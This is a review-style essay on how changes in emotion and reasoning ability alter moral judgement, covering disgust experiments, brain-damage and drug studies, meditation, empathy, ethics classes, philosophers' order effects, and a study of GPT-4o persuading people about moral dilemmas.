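Disgust suits such experiments because researchers can cause it with something morally irrelevant. *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments in which people made moral judgements near a bad smell, in a filthy room, after recalling something revolting or after watching an unpleasant film. Disgust could make people judge more severely in all four, though in the last three this depended on how sensitive they were to their own bodily sensations. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) had found a similar effect in their hypnosis experiment. One of the stories described a student representative who picks discussion topics that will interest both staff and students. A few participants who felt a pang of disgust as they read it thought he was doing something wrong, although they couldn't say what.

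These experiments were famous for about a decade. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, then collected every study they could find, including 20 unpublished ones. Across 50 experiments, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations on average. The average was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, and it fell to −0.01 after they corrected for publication bias. Even the uncorrected average of 0.11 would mean disgust explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements.

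The reviewers found a larger effect when people smelled or tasted something disgusting. The most striking taste experiment was by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, who gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged six offences more harshly, by over a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, 2020). Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, but on a scale from 0 to 100 they rated the offences at about 71 after the bitter drink, 69 after water and 71 after fruit punch. The difference between the bitter drink and water was significant in one of the team's analyses, but the fruit punch raised the ratings just as much, so disgust can hardly be the reason.

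Ghelfi and colleagues did not repeat the 2008 experiments, and Schnall's laboratory at the University of Cambridge maintains on its *Emotions and Morality* page that other researchers have replicated its findings. A defender could also argue that averages hide an effect of disgust on people who are sensitive to their own bodies. Landy and Goodwin could not examine these people separately because too few studies had measured bodily sensitivity. But when David Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment on revolting memories with well over a thousand people, they found no effect of disgust, and bodily sensitivity made no difference.

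Small studies of disgust and moral judgement continue to produce puzzling results. In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 36 students in Guangzhou judge the same six acts on three occasions, with a bottle of fishy, strawberry-scented or plain water in front of them. The students judged acts such as stepping on a kitten's tail more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one, but not acts such as drinking urine. A theory that links disgust to purity would predict this effect above all for acts of the second kind. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, iced water or water at room temperature. Those with a hand in iced water judged most severely, so discomfort alone may have the same effect as disgust.

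Bad moods may not make people morally stricter. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) describes an experiment in which negative emotion made people less willing to say that killing one person to save many was permissible. It also made them less willing to say that *not* killing the person was permissible, so they were more likely to say no to either question.

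A lasting tendency to feel disgust is far more closely related to moral judgement than a smell in the laboratory is. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023), an analysis covering 72,443 people, reports a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people are disgusted and how harshly they judge. That accounts for about 5% of the differences in how harshly people judge, but it is unclear which causes which. Landy and Goodwin point out that a strict person may be disgusted more often because she notices every neighbour who fails to clean up after his dog. Disgust may also have less to do with morality than with germs. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reports that people found even good acts disgusting if they involved possible infection, such as a nurse changing an old man's soiled sheets. Once the researchers separated germs from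 wrongdoing, the link between disgust and immorality largely disappeared.

### Judging without the feeling

Damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, an area low behind the forehead, can take away much of a person's capacity for guilt, embarrassment and empathy while leaving intelligence mostly intact. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people who had suffered such damage as adults, from a burst blood vessel or tumour surgery. The researchers compared their answers to 50 short scenarios with those of 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

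The patients answered normally when a dilemma was impersonal, such as the trolley case with the switch. Like everyone else, they said a parent may not abandon a baby just because it is a burden. They differed only on 13 scenarios in which someone could save several people by doing something horrible with his own hands, such as smothering his baby to keep its crying from revealing where a group is hiding. The odds that a patient would approve were 4.7 times those of a healthy person and 5.4 times those of a person with other brain damage. If a healthy person had an even chance of approving, a patient would approve about 82% of the time.

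Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the usual rules, such as not hurting people and saving more lives where possible. When these two rules conflict, most people's horror decides their answer, but the patients felt little horror. The study had only six patients, but later studies of such patients agree with it, according to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*. Healthy people whose skin reacts more strongly to these dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm, and the patients show no such reaction before endorsing it.

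The opposite pattern appears after damage to the hippocampus, which people need for remembering and for picturing scenes in detail. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did, and that their skin responses indicated more emotional arousal as they decided.

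Reduced emotion cannot fully explain these patients' judgements, though. The patients with prefrontal damage also played a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They rejected unfair offers more often than other people, which looks like too much emotion instead of too little. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that altered emotion alone is too simple an explanation, and notes that the game involved real money while the smothering dilemma was hypothetical. Koenigs and colleagues think the damage dulls concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when provoked. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, these patients also tend to judge acts by their outcomes and overlook what the person intended.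 They may therefore have lost some ability to consider what is not in front of them, as well as some feeling.

Kantians can point out that the patients still rejected every act that everyone else rejected, despite feeling hardly any guilt or empathy. Humeans can reply that the patients had felt both for decades before the damage, and had learned then what is wrong. A 2014 study by Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues gives some support to this reply. It reported that people who had suffered the damage in childhood, especially before the age of five, were more willing to approve of harming others for their own benefit.

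### Pills and mushrooms

Drugs let researchers alter emotion in healthy people for a few hours. In 2010 Crockett and colleagues published an experiment with citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin in the brain. Volunteers considered moral dilemmas after a single dose and, on other days, after a placebo or a drug that acts on a different brain chemical. As Siegel and Crockett describe the results, citalopram made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was up close and distressing. Nearly all of the effect came from participants who scored high on empathy.

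This is roughly the reverse of what prefrontal damage does. The contrast also holds in the money game, where people on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers, even though they judged the offers to be just as unfair.

It is hard to say whether citalopram improved anyone's judgement. The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan worried that a person averse to harming others might fail to act when harm is necessary. Their example was Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a terrorist on a flight in 2009. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence came from imaginary dilemmas with an innocent victim and no agreed solution, whereas everyone thinks Schuringa did right. It adds that the passengers who stayed in their seats were probably just afraid. A later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015),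 used real electric shocks. People on citalopram gave up more money to prevent shocks, both to themselves and to a stranger. A drug that boosts dopamine, another brain chemical, made people less willing to give up money to spare the stranger.

Psychedelic drugs might have longer effects, because people often describe a single experience with them as life-changing. In *Meaningful Psychedelic Experiences Predict Increased Moral Expansiveness*, Olteanu and Moreton (2025) asked people to look back on a meaningful psychedelic experience. Participants reported that they now extended moral concern more widely, and those whose experience had been more mystical reported a larger increase. But the study included only people who already considered their experience meaningful, and people are poor at remembering what they used to think.

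In the newest controlled trial, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 89 healthy people either a placebo or one of two doses of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms (*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*). PsyPost's *Psilocybin triggers lasting changes in personal values for healthy volunteers* reports that participants' personal values changed. The questionnaire covered how people thought their outlook on life had changed, not whether they judged particular acts to be wrong. The capsules looked identical, but most people can tell when they have taken a large dose of a hallucinogen, and those who can may expect it to make them wiser, which could affect their answers.

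In a more direct test, reported in *Effect of Psilocybin on Empathy and Moral Decision-Making*, psilocybin made people respond more strongly to others' emotions than a placebo did, but it did not affect their moral decisions. Small early studies suggested that psychedelics make people less authoritarian. *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* re-examined this with three datasets, including a randomised trial in patients with depression. The result casts doubt on the idea, according to PsyPost's *New research challenges the idea that psychedelics reduce authoritarian attitudes*.

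### Practising compassion

The effects of drugs wear off, but people can also cultivate a feeling through practice. In compassion meditation, a person typically pictures someone they love, wishes for that person to be free of suffering, and then extends the same wish to themselves, to strangers and to people they find difficult. This resembles what M does on her own, except that M also has to work out what she got wrong.

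Helen Weng and colleagues (2013) had volunteers spend half an hour a day for two weeks on either compassion training or an exercise in seeing their own troubles in a better light. Everyone then watched one online player share money unfairly with another, and could spend some of their own money to make the first player hand over more. The compassion group spent an average of $1.14 and the other group $0.62. Paul Condon and colleagues (2013) had a woman on crutches walk into a full waiting room and sigh. Half of the people who had taken an eight-week meditation course, in either mindfulness or compassion, gave her their chair, compared with 16% of people still waiting for the course. The two kinds of course worked equally well, but the study had only 39 participants.

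The largest programme is the ReSource project, which the neuroscientist Tania Singer led in Leipzig and Berlin. About 300 adults trained for up to nine months, in three-month modules on attention to the breath and body, on compassion, and on taking other people's perspectives. Anne Böckler and colleagues (2018) reported that the compassion module increased generosity and helping the most in a series of games and tasks. Training in attention and in perspective-taking had much less effect. So steadier attention alone does not seem to make people kinder, which fits Murdoch's view that attention must be just and loving to count as moral.

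None of these experiments measured participants' judgements of right and wrong. Someone who gives up a chair after a meditation course probably already believed that people should, but hadn't been noticing when others needed one. Shauna Shapiro and colleagues (2012) gave a test of moral reasoning to 25 people who took a mindfulness course, and their scores had improved two months later. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from having taken the same test before.

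Even meditation's effects on kindness may be smaller than they look. Ute Kreplin and colleagues (2018) reviewed randomised studies and found a moderate increase in compassion, but only when a meditation teacher co-wrote the paper and when the comparison group had done nothing. They found no effect on prejudice or aggression.

### A girl on a waiting list

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that moral judgement would often get worse if training made everybody feel more empathy. By empathy he means feeling what another person seems to feel. He compares it to a spotlight that lights up one place and leaves the rest dark, and people tend to point it at those who are near, attractive or like themselves. Empathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, because nobody can feel the pain of a thousand strangers a thousand times over.

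Bloom's best evidence is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995). Students heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. About a third of those told to listen objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had tried to imagine how she felt. Many of them presumably knew that this was unfair to the other children, who were suffering too but had not been interviewed.

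The evidence on how the number of victims affects empathy is weaker. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small and colleagues, people gave about twice as much when they read about one hungry girl in Mali as when they read statistics about millions. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in 2023 with about a thousand people, they found no such difference. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) found that people felt less for eight suffering children than for one, but only when they expected to be asked for money. They argue that people suppress their feelings when helping looks expensive. If so, empathy has fewer fixed limits than Bloom supposes, and people could learn not to suppress it.

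Bloom's alternative is compassion guided by reasoning about what would help. By compassion he means warm concern for others without sharing their pain. There is some evidence that the two feelings differ. Olga Klimecki, Singer and colleagues found that people who practised sharing the distress of sufferers in videos felt worse, and that compassion training afterwards restored their good mood. A nurse who feels every patient's pain will not last long in the job. But these findings don't show that compassion is fair or that it responds to the number of people suffering. A nurse could feel warm concern for a patient who reminds her of her father and forget the man in the next bed. Bloom's objection therefore applies to compassion too, unless something else directs it, such as Hume's correction for distance or a rule about whose turn it is.

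*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links approval of sacrificing one person to save five to weak concern for the victim, in people who have trouble identifying their own feelings. Like the patients with brain damage, they may approve because they mind the one death less. Their approval doesn't show that they reason better about numbers or care more about the other five. There is no point in counting deaths unless someone minds them, and for most people that concern seems to start with feelings like those the students had for Sheri.

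### Size and duration

These changes differ greatly in size. In the hardest dilemmas, Koenigs's patients differed from healthy people by about 0.85 standard deviations, while passing disgust shifted judgements by at most 0.11. The first figure rests on six patients and thirteen scenarios, so it could easily be far off, but the gap is too wide for that to reverse the order. Brain damage is also permanent, whereas researchers measured the effect of citalopram within hours of one dose and that of disgust within minutes. A lasting change in someone's emotional responses can therefore change her moral judgements, mostly when a strong feeling opposes a good result. A bad smell probably can't change them enough to matter. The best guess is that compassion training makes people act on judgements they already held.

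In nearly all of this research, participants read a few lines in which the researcher has already decided what is worth mentioning, so the studies do not test whether people would overlook something like the washing-up. A questionnaire would not have detected the change in M either, because she would have given the same scores before and after to the statements that rudeness is a fault and that spontaneity is charming.

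## Changes in reasoning ability and training

M changed her view of her daughter-in-law by looking again at what she remembered. People might also change their moral judgements by getting better at reasoning about what they already believe. *Reasoning capacity* is the ability to follow inferences, notice inconsistencies and hold several considerations in mind. People differ in this capacity partly from birth, and schools and universities aim to improve it.

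### How better reasoning could change a verdict

Suppose Nora's reasoning improves this year, but she learns nothing new about pigs and nobody argues with her. She might start comparing more of her opinions with each other. Someone with a view about how to treat each of ten animals has 45 pairs of views that could conflict, and few people check more than two or three.

Nora might also follow longer inferences. She already thinks it is wrong to make an animal suffer badly for a small pleasure. She knows that sows in narrow crates suffer badly, that her bacon comes from a farm with such crates, and that buying it helps keep the farm in business. She has never put these beliefs together, and if she did, she would change what she eats for breakfast. But long inferences can easily go wrong. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all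 ten are right is only about 60%, so a good reasoner will sometimes be right to distrust a conclusion even when she can't find a mistake in the argument.

Finally, she might check her first reactions. Psychologists measure this habit with the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its best-known question says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and asks how much the ball costs. Most people think of ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. Anyone who checks can see that the answer is five cents. Moral questions don't allow such a check. A person who overrules her disgust at the brother and sister in Haidt's story may be correcting a mistake or talking herself out of something true.

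### Dogs, pigs and a fugitive

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar developed a model of consistency reasoning, which Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, sets out in five steps. His example is Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving abroad. The steps fit Nora's dogs and pigs equally well:

1. Nora reacts to each case. Eating a dog seems wrong, and eating a pig seems fine.
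2. She notices that the cases look alike, and searches for a difference that would justify her two reactions. Perhaps it matters that dogs are pets.
3. She imagines eating a stray dog that nobody owns. This still seems wrong, so being a pet can't be what matters, and the conflict starts to bother her.
4. She either gives up the reaction that now seems weaker or suggests another difference, such as that farmers breed pigs to be eaten.
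5. If she has suggested another difference, she invents a case to test it, such as a farm that breeds dogs to be eaten, and begins again.

Suppose none of the differences Nora considers justifies treating dogs and pigs differently. She then has three beliefs that can't all be true: eating dogs is wrong, eating pigs is permissible, and there is no morally relevant difference between them. She can drop the first and accept eating dogs, drop the second and stop eating pigs, or drop the third and maintain that there is a difference she hasn't found yet. All three positions are consistent, so consistency can't settle which she should take. In practice she will probably give up whichever belief she holds least firmly, and that depends on the rest of her vantage point. Someone who grew up eating dog might work through the same five steps and conclude that eating either animal is permissible.

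Campbell's own example is Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who was fleeing the Nazis when he collapsed, snow-blind, at a family's door. The mother decided that they had to give him up, because the Nazis would kill the whole family if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The thought of that family surrendering Marius revolted her, and she could see no relevant difference between him and Jan, so the family resolved to save Jan. Paulo points out that she might have answered that the Oslo family should give Marius up too. He adds that handing Jan over might have been right if her first duty was to protect her family.

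The same difficulty comes up when a general principle conflicts with a judgement about a case. Generalists usually keep the principle, while particularists usually keep the judgement. Lerner (2013) argues against generalists by pointing out that people readily accept false generalisations such as "All ducks lay eggs", although drakes don't. A moral principle may similarly sound obvious because nobody is thinking of the exceptions.

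Some hard choices involve no inconsistency. During the German occupation of Paris, a student asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether he should look after his mother or leave to join the Free French. He could sensibly think that both were good, and noticing more conflicts among his opinions would not have helped him choose.

### More people or more consequences

Comparing cases and tracing inferences both take effort. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat moral reasoning as inference by someone with limited time, memory and attention. They call the amount of detail she keeps track of *breadth*, written b. It is the number of individuals or groups she considers separately plus the number of links between them. *Depth*, written H, is how many steps ahead she traces the consequences of an act. In their simplest model, the effort has to fit within a budget B:

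αb + βbH^p ≤ B

Here α is the effort of keeping one item in mind, β is the effort of following it through one step, and p, which is at least 1, sets how quickly effort rises with the number of steps. Suppose α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 60. A person considering 10 items can look five steps ahead, but with 20 items she can look two steps ahead. If her budget doubles to 120, she can follow all 20 items for five steps. Greater capacity could therefore change her verdict by letting her consider people she had left out or results she had not foreseen.

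Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with an online forum that has two extremists, two moderates and one well-connected user who links them. A moderator can punish only the extremists, or the connector as well. Punishment immediately makes a user less extreme, but it also causes resentment, which spreads. The table shows how moderators who think different numbers of steps ahead rate each option. Higher numbers are better.

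| Steps considered | Punish the extremists | Punish the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

The moderators in this example all have the same values and know the same facts. One who looks two steps ahead punishes all three users, because this quickly stops the extremists from influencing the moderates. One who looks ten steps ahead spares the connector, whose resentment at being punished would eventually reach everybody. Kanwal and colleagues call the value lost through limited reasoning *regret*, which is about 0.32 here. A moderator who thinks of all three users as "the troublemakers" loses just as much however far ahead she looks, because she can't treat them differently.

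This shows how better reasoning could change a judgement without a new premise, but it is not evidence that people reason like this. The result depends on the numbers chosen, including how slowly resentment fades. The model also assumes that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare in the long run. Kanwal and colleagues interpret rival ethical theories as different ways to save effort, with duties reducing the options a person has to consider. They admit that these are caricatures, and a Kantian would certainly deny that the rule against killing is a way to save effort. They rely on the same assumption when they suggest building artificial intelligence systems whose moral reasoning expands as their resources grow, instead of copying human judgements made under human limits.

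### Good reasoners and hard dilemmas

If reasoning capacity affects moral judgement, better reasoners should judge some cases differently. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test either before or after sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person to save several. People who took the test first approved of the sacrifice more often, and people with higher scores also tended to approve more.

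In a second experiment, Paxton and his colleagues used Haidt's story about the brother and sister. Some participants read a good argument in the pair's defence, that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, so the disgust is no guide to a case with contraception. Others read a bad argument, that making love puts more love in the world. The good argument made people more lenient than the bad one, but only if they had to think for two minutes before answering.

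Later studies complicated the first result. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2021) found in eight studies that better and more reflective reasoners were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, though not because they cared less about harm. However, Nick Byrd and Paul Conway (2019) found that people who did well on logical puzzles, as opposed to arithmetical ones, were more inclined both to consider how many lives would be saved and to refuse to do harm. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people to answer very quickly and then again after thinking. Most of those who ended up favouring the sacrifice had favoured it from the start.

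These comparisons between people can't show that reasoning ability changes anyone's judgement, because good reasoners also differ from others in education, age, religion and much else. Experiments that make people reflect more, or less, test cause and effect better. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, describe a review of such experiments, most of which found no significant effect on moral judgement. When the reviewer pooled the largest group of them and corrected for publication bias, he found no evidence that reflection makes people favour the sacrifice. Paxton's first result therefore looks like an unreliable guide to what reflection does in general. But a few minutes of extra thought is a small change, so these experiments provide little evidence about what years of practice might do.

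Researchers have also studied how intelligence relates to the *moral foundations* people endorse. These are the broad concerns that Haidt and others think underlie moral judgement, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates (2025) found that British adults who scored higher on cognitive tests endorsed the foundations less strongly. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2014) found that more reflective Americans were less likely to treat incest between consenting siblings as a moral matter. Perhaps better reasoners are more willing to question their intuitions. Or they may just be more reluctant to agree with sweeping statements on a questionnaire, which would lower their scores on every foundation.

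McAuliffe and McCullough (2019) conclude from correlational research that differences in intelligence and reflection explain much moral disagreement. The correlations don't justify that conclusion, since they don't establish the direction of influence or rule out a common cause.

### Brothers, sisters and school-leavers

Comparing siblings' genes avoids some of these problems. Each full sibling inherits a random half of each parent's genes. Researchers can add up thousands of tiny genetic differences associated with doing well on cognitive tests into a *polygenic score*. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to hold different political views, the cause can't be the parents' income or the neighbourhood, because the siblings shared both.

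Tobias Edwards and colleagues (2024) compared siblings in more than 300 biological and adoptive families. Within families, siblings with higher polygenic scores were more socially liberal and less authoritarian. Measured intelligence predicted the same differences, even after the researchers controlled for education and income.

This study is probably the best evidence that cognitive ability affects people's values, but it doesn't show that the effect comes from better moral reasoning. The genes involved may also affect how long people stay in education, whom they meet there, and how much they like new ideas. A clever sibling may adopt liberal views because her university friends hold them, and in another country or century she might have learned different views from her friends. The study also measured broad political attitudes, which overlap with moral judgements but are not the same.

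Raising the school-leaving age creates another natural experiment, because pupils born just after the cut-off have to stay longer than those born just before it. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall (2019) used six such reforms in five western European countries. People kept at school longer by the reforms were less opposed to immigration decades later. The design supports a causal claim about those who would otherwise have left early, but it doesn't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of a better job, which may make a person less worried about competition from immigrants.

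Other evidence suggests that education changes people less than a comparison of more and less educated people implies. Bram Lancee and Oriane Sarrasin (2015) followed young people in Switzerland and found that their attitudes to immigrants changed little during their education. Those who went furthest had mostly been more favourable already. Ralph Scott (2022) followed British people born in 1970 and found that going to university made them somewhat less authoritarian and less racially prejudiced, but more right-wing about the economy. The political shift was mixed, as it was for the migrants from Mizoram.

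### What students learn

Psychologists in Kohlberg's tradition test moral reasoning directly. In the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s, people read dilemmas such as Heinz's and rate how much various considerations matter. They score higher if they give more weight to general principles than to convention or self-interest. Students usually score considerably higher at the end of university than at the start. This alone is weak evidence that university improves moral reasoning, because the students are also four years older and some of their weaker classmates have left.

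Researchers also dispute what the test measures. Nicholas Emler and colleagues (1983) asked conservative students to fill it in as a left-wing radical would, and their scores rose. If the test measured only how well they could reason, pretending to be someone else shouldn't have helped. Some of the improvement at university may therefore come from students picking up opinions that score well on the test.

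Courses in professional ethics have modest effects. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) cites reviews that found average improvements of 0.29 standard deviations for business ethics and 0.48 for science ethics. The measures include whether students give the answers their profession considers appropriate, so a student could score higher by learning the rules about conflicts of interest.

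If practice in argument changes how people reason, philosophy students should change more than others. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez (2025) analysed records from more than half a million American undergraduates. Those who majored in philosophy did better than every other group on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, and reported more curiosity and open-mindedness. They had started university with high scores, but they remained ahead after the researchers adjusted for this. This makes it more likely that philosophy itself helped, though people who choose the subject might have improved faster anyway. Prinzing and Vazquez didn't test whether the students' moral judgements had changed.

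Oktar and colleagues asked 137 students in an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton about 12 controversies, including eating meat, abortion and reparations for slavery, at the start and end of term. They compared these students with 62 who took psychology courses instead. On a seven-point scale, the philosophy students' views moved on average about a quarter of a point further than the psychology students' did, in one direction or the other. The philosophy students also said they relied more on deliberation and less on intuition.

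The students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, while those who came to rely more on deliberation only became more confident. Oktar and colleagues conclude that philosophy changes minds mainly by making students doubt their intuitions. However, the link between relying less on intuition and changing views was very weak, and students may have said they relied less on intuition because they had changed their minds. In a more direct test, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half of the philosophy students to reflect on how intuition can mislead them. This made hardly any difference, perhaps because the exercise was too slight or the group too small.

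### When philosophers answer in a different order

A trained reasoner should at least give the same verdict whichever case comes first. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of cases affected philosophers' judgements as much as other people's. In the trolley cases, people who first read about pushing a man in front of a trolley to save others were more likely to judge that act and diverting the trolley with a switch alike.

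The order also influenced which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than causing a death as a side effect. It would justify approving of the switch while condemning the push. A philosopher who started with the switch was more likely to judge the two cases differently, and then more likely to endorse a principle that explained why. She may believe she judged the cases by that principle, although she accepted it partly because of how she had judged them.

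Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tried to remove the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering and consider other ways of describing the case. The participants also read about a disease expected to kill 800 people. People usually prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble, but they prefer the gamble when the same programme is described as one in which 600 will certainly die. Having to wait and reflect made no difference, and philosophers, including those who said they were experts on these problems, were swayed by the wording and the order as easily as the other participants.

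Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that other researchers have confirmed the findings, although nobody forms a considered view of killing in fifteen seconds while filling in a questionnaire. Philosophers do better than most people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so their training or talent seems to protect them from some errors but not from this one.

Campbell and Kumar see order effects more favourably. They think that someone who condemns the push and then becomes stricter about the switch is trying to treat like cases alike, so the effect is evidence of consistency reasoning. Rehren and Blunden reply that psychologists have several other explanations. They add that the effect, about half a point on a seven-point scale, is far too small to explain how somebody might come to reject slavery. Small changes could add up if people reasoned about a subject often and the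 changes lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people long enough to find out.

If Campbell and Kumar are right, the order effect is a case of *path dependence*, in which a person's final view depends on the order in which she encounters experiences and arguments. Two careful philosophers could both make their judgements consistent and still disagree about the switch because they had read different cases first.

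### A class on eating meat

It would help to know how much an argument can do without any change in a person's reasoning ability. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students at a Californian university to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The meat group read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short video.

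A few days later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Students might have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted, but the researchers also had campus receipts for 495 of them. In the meat group, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 25%. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, it fell from 52% to 45%. The charity group's purchases didn't change.

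In the earlier experiment, all the teaching assistants in the meat group were vegetarians and many students had watched at least part of the video, so Rachels's argument may not have caused the change. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) used assistants with a variety of diets and showed film of factory farms in only half of the classes. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between classes that saw the film and those that didn't. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among 113 students whose receipts were available, but stayed level among 226 students who hadn't taken the classes. The film may have had some extra effect on purchases. Students were not assigned to the comparison group at random, so the earlier experiment is better evidence that the class caused the change.

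In a similar experiment in economics classes, Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2020) gave students a talk on meat, climate change and health. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually rose again over the academic year. But in a longer analysis, Jalil and colleagues (2023) found a reduction that lasted three years. Documentaries seem to have less effect. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found that a 20-minute film greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate.

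Ethics professors have heard the arguments many more times than these students. In *The Moral Lives of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 60% of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. Yet about 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a similar share to the other two groups. Years of argument may have changed the ethicists' judgement but not what they ate, or people who already worried about animals may have been more likely to become ethicists.

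### Arguing with a machine

Students in a class respond to their teachers and to each other as well as to the arguments, so conversations with a computer program come closer to showing the effect of argument alone. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a large language model, which is a program that has learned to hold conversations from vast amounts of text. They instructed one version to argue from moral rules and another to argue from overall results.

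In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, alone. Half of the dilemmas involved a harm that would bring a large benefit, and half a similar harm that would bring too little benefit to justify it. This lets researchers calculate two separate scores:

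U = c − i

D = i / (1 − U)

Here c is the share of harms a person rejects when the benefit is too small, and i is the share she rejects even when the benefit is large. U measures how far results determine her answers, and D measures how strongly she rejects harm when results don't determine them. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms with small benefits and five of the ten with large benefits has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. D can't be calculated for anyone who always goes by results, because U is then 1 and the formula for D divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five such people from their two studies.

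Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in D and 0.98 in U, each in the direction their version had argued for. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are very large for a conversation of two or three exchanges per dilemma. Canvassers' arguments for including immigrants had no effect, though people probably care more about immigration policy than about imaginary emergencies.

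The participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this. Their second study gives some evidence of a broader change. After talking to one of the versions or to neither, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies that the conversations had not mentioned. People who had talked to the rule-based version had higher D scores, and people with higher D scores tended to give less support to new policies of all kinds, from abortion rights to gun restrictions. The results-based version had no comparable effect. But the researchers assigned people to conversations, not to D scores, so the link between the scores and the policy ratings might have another cause.

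People in these studies could change their minds without becoming better reasoners. The two versions persuaded people of opposite things, so at least one group's answers did not improve, and being persuaded by a well-made argument does not by itself show that someone reasons well.

### Clever people defending their side

If Haidt is right that people reason like lawyers, defending judgements they have already made, then able reasoners are just better at defending theirs. Matthew Stanley and colleagues tested something close to this in 2018. People made a decision about a dilemma and then read reasons for it, against it or both. Most kept their original decision whatever they read, and they rated the reasons on their own side as better.

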